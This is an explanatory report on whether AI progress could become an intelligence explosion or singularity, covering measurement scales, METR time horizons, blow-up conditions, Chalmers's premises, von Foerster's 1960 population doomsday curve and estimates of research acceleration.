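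Hutter doubts that human intelligence is the maximum, and so does Chalmers, who argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, which are more intelligent than worms. Nothing in this sequence suggests that it should end with us, though it doesn't show how far it continues.

### How a maximum can look like a singularity

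Hutter also shows that a change of scale can create an apparent singularity. Suppose that perfect chess has intelligence I = 1, and that the best program at time t has intelligence t. It improves steadily and reaches perfection at t = 1. Now measure the same program by 1/(1 - I):

| Time | Intelligence I | Rescaled intelligence 1/(1 - I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
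| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The last column follows the hyperbolic curve from the start of this report, although the program plays the same in both columns. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program scoring 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

The rescaled numbers can still be meaningful. If I were the share of games that the program plays without a mistake, 1/(1 - I) would be the average number of games until its first mistake. A program that makes a mistake in one game in 1,000 may be much more useful than one that does so in one game in 100, even though their shares differ by less than one percentage point. But an infinite value would mean only that the program no longer makes mistakes.

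Ord discusses the same problem with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. An Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points to 100 to 1. Suppose that a program gains 100 points a year:

| Year | Elo rating | Strength | Expected share of points against the original program |
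|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 | 99% |
| 12 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Progress in chess is linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and it almost stops when measured by results against the original program. Ord mentions papers that contrast merely linear progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, but the same chess progress could just as well be called exponential.

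Whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Elo and strength are similar because a logarithm has no upper limit. If strength rose as 1/(1 - t), its base-10 logarithm would be only 1, 2 and 3 at t = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, but it would still pass every finite level before t = 1. So people who disagree about using a logarithmic scale can still agree about whether there is a singularity, although they may disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential.

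The share of points against a fixed opponent is not similar to either measure, because it can't exceed 100%. For cases like this, Ord borrows the distinction in physics between a coordinate singularity, which can be removed by changing coordinates, and an essential singularity, which can't. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates. They could not remove the infinity at the centre in the same way.

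His main example for AI is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. It becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. Perfect reliability on some type of task may be hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical, so this singularity could happen. It would be a singularity in Hutter's general sense, because an observable quantity would become infinite, but not an intelligence singularity.

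A narrow measure can also become infinite while a broader one stays finite. Models of a software explosion usually use computational efficiency as a stand-in for intelligence, but Ord notes that even unlimited efficiency might not make an AI system good at tasks whose results can't be graded automatically.

### METR's time horizons

One popular measure of AI progress seems to avoid the problem by using hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, so it is shorter.

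METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would pass 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, in under two years, but this trend alone would never make it infinite.

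The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

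Long horizons are also hard to estimate when there are few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's new tasks take people much longer, which should make long horizons easier to estimate.

Hours don't form Lewis's interval scale, because they measure human effort, not difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When the length of tasks AI can complete doubles rapidly, AI may be improving faster, or it may only have reached a range where longer tasks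 are not much harder.

### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Ord points out that a time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. To see why, suppose that an AI system has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. This is simpler than METR's own method, but it shows how the two quantities are related:

| 50% time horizon | Chance of getting through one hour's worth of work |
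|---|---|
| 27 hours | 97.5% |
| 270 hours | 99.7% |
| 2,700 hours | 99.97% |
| infinite | 100% |

On this assumption, two more years at the current rate would multiply the horizon by 100 but raise the hourly success rate by only two and a half percentage points. Both numbers accurately describe the same improvement, because the small rise in reliability would allow a system to finish projects of more than a year that it would now almost certainly fail.

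A system with an infinite horizon, as METR defines it, would succeed at least half the time on tasks of the kind METR tests, however long they were. If it succeeded every time, it would be very valuable, because much of the work in software and AI research consists of long projects, and it could do a great deal of that work.

An infinite horizon would not mean infinite intelligence, or even that the system was as intelligent as a human in every way. Ord says the tasks may not test abilities such as continuous learning, learning from few examples, and creativity. Another system with an infinite horizon might solve much harder problems or use far less computing. The scale also can't easily represent abilities beyond the human level, because a task that no person can complete has no human completion time.

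METR's tests of judgement show that progress on one kind of task doesn't guarantee equal ability on another. In coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so this gap may close.

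### An explosion without a definition of intelligence

Chalmers offers a way to argue for an explosion without assuming that general intelligence exists. His argument needs only two abilities, which he calls G and H. G has to be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. H is an ability that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, and it has to rise whenever G rises far enough. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode unless something intervenes, and H will explode with it.

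The process doesn't have to continue forever. If each generation has 10% more G than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If H grows more slowly than G, and a large enough increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73 generations.

Most abilities that people care about don't amplify themselves. Scientific ability might rise along with programming ability, but Chalmers is less sure about wisdom or happiness. He adds that increasing a self-amplifying ability, G, needn't increase another ability, H, in the same system. Better designers may not be happier, for example, but they might be better at designing happy systems. METR's results suggest why the link between abilities matters, since today's models can be excellent at programming but poor at designing useful tests.

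Chalmers doesn't have to combine all abilities into one number, but he still needs a scale for G. "Proportionately more" means something only if we can say that one system has, for example, 10% more programming ability than another. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage improvements would become equal additions, so they would no longer count as proportionate. Chalmers concedes that his original argument about intelligence almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitions well enough for a large increase to count as superintelligence.

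Genewein and colleagues compare AI with people, which avoids the need for a numerical scale. They use "AGI" for a system about as capable as a median human on most intellectual tasks. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so at least ten times as fast. It must also do this in virtually every field, so a program that is superhuman only at Go doesn't qualify.

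The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues explain that otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no AI system could ever count as superhuman. The researchers considered requiring instead that a large group of people could add nothing to the system's performance, but this might be much harder to meet, because people can use AI to increase their own abilities.

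With a standard like this, one could in principle observe an intelligence explosion. One would record when AI reached the level of a median human and when it surpassed the large organisation, and see whether months or decades had passed in between. This wouldn't require measuring how many times more intelligent the second system was. The same method can't identify an intelligence singularity, because outperforming an organisation of any size requires only finite ability.

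## When does accelerating growth become a singularity?

In Chalmers's example of a combined explosion, each machine takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Both improvements compound, but intelligence can become infinite by a fixed date only because the speed doubles.

| Generations completed | Intelligence (1 at the start) | Years taken if speed doubles each time | Years taken if speed stays the same |
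|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.875 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.996 | 20 |
| 50 | 117 | just under 4 | 100 |
| 100 | 13,781 | just under 4 | 200 |
| infinitely many | infinite | 4 | never |

Without the speed-up, intelligence grows by 10% every two years, which is only exponential growth.

With the speed-up, most of the increase in intelligence would come just before the singularity. When the tenth generation is finished, the singularity is a day and a half away, but the machines are only 2.6 times as intelligent as the original. Two minutes before the singularity, they are 6.7 times as intelligent. To become 100 times as intelligent, they would have to complete generations in less than a microsecond each. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process at some point, but argues that speed and intelligence might first come close to their physical limits. In this example, however, generations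 would become impossibly short long before intelligence came close to its limit.

### The blow-up condition

In the equation used so far, dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^r with f(A), which can be any function of A.

To find out whether A becomes infinite, we can add up the time it takes to climb. At level A, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes:

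t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, there is a singularity at time t*. Otherwise, A never becomes infinite. Ord also requires f(A) to stay above zero as A increases, because growth would stop if it reached zero.

A borderline case is f(A) = A log A, using natural logarithms. The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. But the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n years, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take infinitely long, even though each is shorter than the one before.

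This produces double exponential growth, in which A is an exponential of an exponential. The table compares it with the two more familiar kinds. All three curves start at A = e (about 2.7) and initially grow at a rate of 1 per year.

| Years | Exponential: f(A) = A | Double exponential: f(A) = A log A | Hyperbolic: f(A) = A²/e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 27.2 |
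| 1 | 7.4 | 15.2 | infinite |
| 2 | 20 | 1,618 | no meaningful value |
| 3 | 55 | about 530 million | no meaningful value |

The double exponential curve passes 10^100 after about five and a half years, while the exponential curve takes 229 years to do so. The double exponential curve is still finite at every date.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books did the most to popularise "the singularity", thought double exponential growth more plausible than growth to infinity. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to see how we could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Kurzweil reasoned that A log A can arise from two separate effects. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A, total progress is proportional to A log A.

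Ord finds this possible but fragile, because a little duplicated work or a slight increase in the difficulty of research would change the result. With continuous equations, only a narrow range separates exponential growth from a singularity. He thinks the range becomes much wider once we account for AI improving in steps.

### Improvement in steps

A differential equation treats every improvement as feeding back instantly. Ord compares this feedback to the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. People barely notice steps that short, and a smooth curve describes them well, but a step in AI research may take months or years.

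Suppose each generation takes exactly one year and adds the square of the current capability. If this growth were continuous, capability starting at 1 would become infinite after one year. In yearly steps, it instead goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten years the number has more than 200 digits, but it is still finite, because ten finite additions can't produce infinity.

Ord's general result for improvement in steps is that capability has a singularity exactly when two things are true:

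- The generation times shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level if the generations continue forever.

If infinitely many generations take four years in total and capability grows without bound, then capability passes every finite level within those four years, because for any level some generation exceeds it, and every generation finishes before the four years are up. If the generation times add up to infinity instead, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. And if capability has an upper bound, no number of generations can take it past that bound.

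Here is how the theorem applies to variations on Chalmers's example:

| Each new machine is | Time for infinitely many generations | Intelligence rises towards | Intelligence singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| twice as fast and 10% more intelligent | 4 years | infinity | yes |
| twice as fast, with 0.1 added to its intelligence | 4 years | infinity | yes |
| 10% more intelligent but no faster | infinite | infinity | no |
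| twice as fast, with intelligence gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 4 years | 1.21 | no |

Chalmers mentions the shrinking gains in the last row as one way his argument could fail. In that case, speed would become infinite after four years, while intelligence would end up only 21% above where it started.

Large gains per generation can't produce a singularity if generation times don't shrink fast enough. Ord imagines a process whose nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years, but there is no singularity because the generation times add up to infinity. In a second process, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Starting from 1, capability takes almost nine years to reach 10 and about 63 years to reach 100. This process would look far less explosive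 than the first for most of a century, but its generation times have a finite sum, so its capability becomes infinite after about 101 years.

Capability's doubling time can be misleading for the same reason. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, capability doubles about every 34 days in the fifth year and every 17 days in the sixth. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the generation time is always a year, which rules out a singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and later reinforcement learning.

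### Floors and ceilings

Ord expects generation times to reach a floor instead of shrinking to zero. A floor would prevent the singularity but still allow an enormous explosion. If Chalmers's machines can never complete a generation in less than a month, the first five generations still take just under four years. After that there is one generation a month, and intelligence roughly triples each year. Ten years after the start, the machines are about 1,700 times as intelligent as the original, compared with 1.6 times if every generation had taken two years.

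Ord expects an explosion of this kind to pass through several phases:

| Stage of the explosion | Generation time | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | roughly constant | exponential, at the human rate |
| AI does more and more of it | falling | faster than exponential |
| Generation time has reached its floor | constant | exponential, at a much higher rate |
| Capability approaches its ceiling | constant | slows down and levels off |

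Only the second stage looks like the approach to a singularity. A hyperbolic curve might fit that stage well and predict infinity at a particular date, but growth becomes exponential before then, so the predicted singularity does not occur.

These phases depend on each generation improving capability by a fixed percentage. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once generation time stopped falling. If capability reached its ceiling while generation time was still falling, the fast exponential phase might never happen.

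The ceiling could be well below the greatest possible intelligence. Even the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible program for the same computers. Training data may lack information that people rarely write down, or the original AI may have a flaw that its successors can't overcome. A system may also become so large and complicated that further changes do as much harm as good. Ord therefore warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level, or in a perfectly rational mind.

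### Delays and diverted effort

A fixed delay prevents a singularity even if research is continuous. Li, Gao and colleagues prove this for the software feedback model. In their version, today's research labour depends on how efficient AI was some time ago, because an improvement helps researchers only after a company has trained and deployed a system that uses it.

Suppose the delay is three months. The AI systems available over the next three months depend on improvements that already exist, so they can do only a finite amount of research in that time. The following three months then start from a finite level, and the same reasoning applies. With the central estimates from the GovAI paper, efficiency would eventually be squared about every 6.4 months, which is double exponential growth, like Kurzweil's curve. A system 1,000 times as efficient as today's would improve to a million times today's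 efficiency after about six months, and to a trillion times after about six more.

The proof assumes that all the feedback goes through the delay, so it doesn't cover a model with a second, instantaneous feedback loop. But Ord's theorem suggests that a second loop would have to be truly instantaneous, or get faster without limit, to bring the singularity back.

Li, Gao and colleagues also ask what happens if some of the AI researchers work on other things, such as safety. Permanently diverting half of them makes the wait for the singularity about 2.6 times as long but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the diverted share has to keep rising as AI improves. With the same central estimates, diverting 47% when AI is ten times as efficient as today, and 85% when it is 1,000 times as efficient, would be just enough to make growth exponential. Even then, safety research might not keep up. In one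 of their examples, capability grows only exponentially and almost all labour eventually goes into overseeing AI, but oversight keeps falling further behind.

### When the date is random

Smooth equations give a single time until the singularity, such as the 19 months mentioned earlier, but real discoveries come at irregular intervals. Li, Gao and colleagues therefore let improvements arrive at random, each one raising efficiency by the same percentage and making the next likely to arrive sooner. They use the GovAI paper's exponent of 1.39, which is 0.39 above the threshold for a singularity, and start at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. This part of their work leaves out delays.

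| Gain from each improvement | Average time to the singularity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

In this model, randomness affects when the singularity happens, but not whether it happens. When progress comes from many small improvements, the randomness averages out and the date is fairly predictable. If progress depends on a few big breakthroughs, the singularity could come in seven months or almost five years.

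The date also doesn't become easier to predict, relative to the time remaining, as it gets closer. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the remaining time is always likely to be between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. When a doubling takes a month, the singularity is probably two to seven months away, and when a doubling takes a day, it is probably two to seven days away. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The model starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would have to begin preparing before the model's starting point.

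These figures assume a known exponent, but the exponent is uncertain. Using a rough distribution based on one published estimate of the returns ratio, Li, Gao and colleagues find a 74% chance that the ratio is high enough for a singularity. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though the model always reaches a singularity in these cases. An exponent only slightly above the threshold puts the singularity extremely far in the future, and such exponents are likely enough to make the average infinite.

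### How soon could anyone tell?

Li, Gao and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see before telling accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. They make the task as easy as they can. The observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate at which improvements arrive, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. The number of improvements needed is then approximately:

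n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(-2/3)

Here ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next, and z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, z is 1.645. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10% and the exponent is 0.39 above the threshold, ℓ is 0.39 × log(1.1), or about 0.037. The formula then gives about 29 improvements, close to the exact minimum of 30.

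The number is so large because each improvement shortens the average wait for the next by only about 4%, while individual waits vary widely by chance. The evidence accumulates slowly at first, then faster, because the gap between steady and accelerating progress keeps widening. After n improvements, the total evidence is roughly proportional to ℓ²n³, which explains the powers in the formula. By the thirtieth improvement, AI is 17 times as efficient as at the start and improvements are arriving three times as often.

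| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

A real observer would have a harder task. Li, Gao and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that someone who didn't know the initial rate would need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. In practice, people see papers and new models, which are not the same as improvements that make research faster.

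Success would show only that progress was accelerating, which doesn't imply a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value after a year and about 81 million times after two, but it would never become infinite.

No finite record of AI progress can show whether growth will become a singularity, because the blow-up condition depends on what happens at every level of capability up to infinity. Progress might be hyperbolic until AI is a million times as capable as today and then become exponential, or the reverse could happen. Observations made before that point could not rule out either change.

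Starting from A = e, growth at the rate f(A) = A(log A)^1.01 leads to a singularity after exactly 100 years, while growth at the rate f(A) = A log A never does. Yet at any given level of A up to 10^100, the two rates differ by less than 6%. No measure of AI capability is close to precise enough to distinguish them.

Measurements can still be useful. Ord would see some evidence for a singularity if doubling AI capability more than doubled the rate of progress, and some evidence against one if it didn't. He would also want to know whether that relationship was changing and how much further generation times could fall. A clear physical minimum for generation times would be better evidence about whether growth can be singular than several more years of capability scores.

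### The population that did not become infinite

A model breaks down where it predicts an infinity, so Ord suggests reading the date t* as a deadline by which some factor outside the model must take over. The model may fail much earlier than t*.

The best-known example is *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, whose predicted date has now passed. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published it in *Science* in 1960. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years and found that population was roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of about 2. Their explanation also resembled the arguments about AI research. They thought that people who can communicate and cooperate become better at overcoming natural hazards as their numbers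 grow.

Von Foerster and his colleagues didn't mean the exact day seriously. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen tells Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. But the curve was a good fit. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with the population figures available in their own times, Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300. Estimates of the date would have grown more precise for a thousand years, although the event was never going to happen.

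The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula nevertheless remained fairly accurate until about 1993. So the population stayed close to a curve heading for infinity for roughly three decades after its growth had stopped accelerating. Anyone who checked only the population's size would have noticed the change much too late. The same could happen with a measure of AI capability, which is a good reason to watch its growth rate as well as its level.

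Demographers objected at the time that population could not double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, according to the *Science* article quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). This minimum generation time was enough to rule out an infinite population, but it would not have helped much in predicting the actual one. On the 1960 curve, the doubling time doesn't fall below nine months until about the middle of 2025, when the population would have been some 120 billion, compared with a real population of a little over eight billion.

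Slashdot also quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who calls the forecast a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional periods of history. Rocha (2026) replies in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never expected the doomsday to arrive. Rocha reads von Foerster's paper as partly a joke, with the serious point that social, biological or ecological limits would bring population under control first. The paper does discuss how to keep population constant, which it estimates would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

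The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk notes. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. They did so decades before the world would have run out of room, and for reasons the equation did not include.

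## Which conclusions about superhuman AI follow from which claim?

A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion don't imply each other without extra premises, and neither implies an intelligence singularity. An intelligence singularity would include an intelligence explosion, because intelligence can't become infinite without first rising far above the human level at an increasing rate. The singularity would also require unlimited computing resources.

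In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes a common view that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Williams points out that each of these claims combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. People can therefore agree about the direction while disagreeing about almost everything else.

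The table separates six conclusions that people often draw.

| Conclusion | Would a speed explosion be enough? | Would an intelligence explosion be enough? | Would an intelligence singularity be enough? | Could it be true without any of them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will exceed every human | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI will far exceed human organisations | only if AI is already about as capable as people | if it goes far enough | yes | yes |
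| There will be little time to react | no | if it is fast enough | yes, near the end | yes |
| The first developer will gain a decisive lead | not by itself | not by itself | not by itself | yes |
| Humans will be unable to follow or predict events | yes, for following AI that runs on the faster computers | yes, for predicting details | yes | yes |
| AI will be able to do anything physically possible | no | no | no | no |

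### AI that exceeds every human

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI far more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three premises assume that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or AI systems not to build successors might stop them. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle.

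Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation. If the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and the simulation would be a human-level AI. He also argues that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it much faster. In his later reply to commentators, he relied less on the evolutionary argument, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that even if evolution almost never produces intelligence, anyone who asks how often it does must live somewhere it did.

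Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create the first human-level AI, because some methods are hard to extend to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers notes that getting better at sexual reproduction would not make our children geniuses, and that beyond some point, making a brain emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent. A learning algorithm is more promising, because people can usually improve it or train it for longer.

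Neither premise requires AI to improve itself. If human researchers slowly improved AI for a century until it was slightly better than the best person at everything, the first conclusion in the table would be true without any explosion.

### From better to far better

The third premise relies on Good's idea that better machines design better machines. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold for every kind of system, and it doesn't have to hold forever, because a hundred generations of machines might be enough.

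The argument doesn't require a speed explosion, and nothing has to become infinite. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps, as calculated earlier. If every step took seven months, all 49 would take less than 29 years, which is within Chalmers's "decades". He suggests that the steps would be quick because AI would run on much faster hardware than the brain, but that hardware wouldn't have to keep getting faster.

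The most serious objection is that returns may diminish, as in the earlier example where shrinking gains left intelligence only 21% above its starting point. AI would then surpass us, but never by much. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection, saying that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit.

Chalmers replied that his argument defines each step as an increase of at least a fixed size, so McDermott's series contradicts the proportionality thesis but doesn't make the argument invalid. He also defended the thesis, saying he expects 10% more design ability to produce breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He expects more intelligent designers to find new methods when the old ones stop working. They might also see a promising design quite different from the current one and go straight to it, without working through small modifications.

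This makes it plausible that AI could go some way beyond the human level, but it doesn't show how far. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument for the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls much the same issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and identifies it as the key one. The estimates of the returns ratio discussed earlier are the closest thing to data, but they measure the efficiency of algorithms rather than the intelligence of designers.

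A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that shows how much depends on the thesis. A superteacher would be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. But teachers have trained teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity may limit them anyway. AI designers have more freedom, since they can replace the "brain" as well as train it. Still, the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish an explosion.

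Chalmers also argues that even if the best possible algorithms are only slightly better than ours, a large enough increase in speed and numbers could produce something close to superintelligence. His example is a being that does the work of the Manhattan Project in a second. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI could never be far more capable than people, but it replaces the third premise with one about how much computing will grow.

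### AI that exceeds human organisations

An AI system could be more intelligent than any single person and still achieve less than a large company. Designing an airliner, for example, takes thousands of engineers. Genewein and colleagues therefore set the much higher standard described earlier, under which a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of experts.

They describe four routes from human-level AI to this standard: more computing and data, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of AI systems working together, and recursive improvement. Only the last is Good's feedback loop. The others could happen quickly or slowly, and several could happen at once.

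Groups of AI systems have advantages that human organisations lack. A company can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, whereas every new human employee needs training. Identical copies can also share what they learn without putting it into words. If one copy spent a month learning a country's tax law, ten thousand copies could know it as soon as the company had enough computers to run them.

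These advantages grow with computing power, even if no individual copy is more intelligent than a person. So once human-level AI exists, a speed explosion could be enough for AI to surpass human organisations. But the copies would have to work well together, and Genewein and colleagues say the behaviour of such large groups is poorly understood.

### A century of progress in a decade

Whether people have time to react depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast they can respond. An intelligence explosion that took twenty years might leave time for several elections, new laws and a good deal of safety research, while far less dramatic growth could leave less time if it happened faster.

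Ord imagines that AI makes AI research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. Each year would then bring a decade of progress. If progress had been linear, it would still be linear, only steeper. But a company that released a new model every six months would make five years of progress between releases. Ord thinks this could be dangerously fast, because AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research and society's ability to understand them. People would also have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived. For comparison, METR's central estimate of the current speed-up at Anthropic is a factor of about two.

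In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology as a whole could advance ten times as fast. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount AI could do grows about 25-fold. This is because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year and the computing available to run models grows 2.5-fold.

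AI's contribution can grow at this rate for years without making much difference to the total. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do. After a year of 25-fold growth, the world's total research effort is only 28% higher. In the second year, it rises nearly sixfold. An observer might think AI's growth had suddenly sped up, although its rate hadn't changed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. This allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. They then consider a conservative scenario for the ten years after AI does as much research as people:

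| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the largest models | none | none |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Computing used to run models | 2-fold | 1,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 10-million-fold |

They estimate that this would bring more than three centuries of progress in ten years. The scenario has no software feedback loop, and the calculation doesn't require AI researchers to become more intelligent, because all the gains could go into running more of them. The calculation doesn't require growth in computing either, because efficiency alone improves 10,000-fold, well above the required 600-fold. Efficiency might improve more slowly, though, if computing stopped growing.

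Slow experiments are the main weakness of this estimate. Extra thinking can't make a drug trial finish sooner, and a laboratory needs equipment as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. They add that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Overall progress is also an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could compensate for slow ones in medicine.

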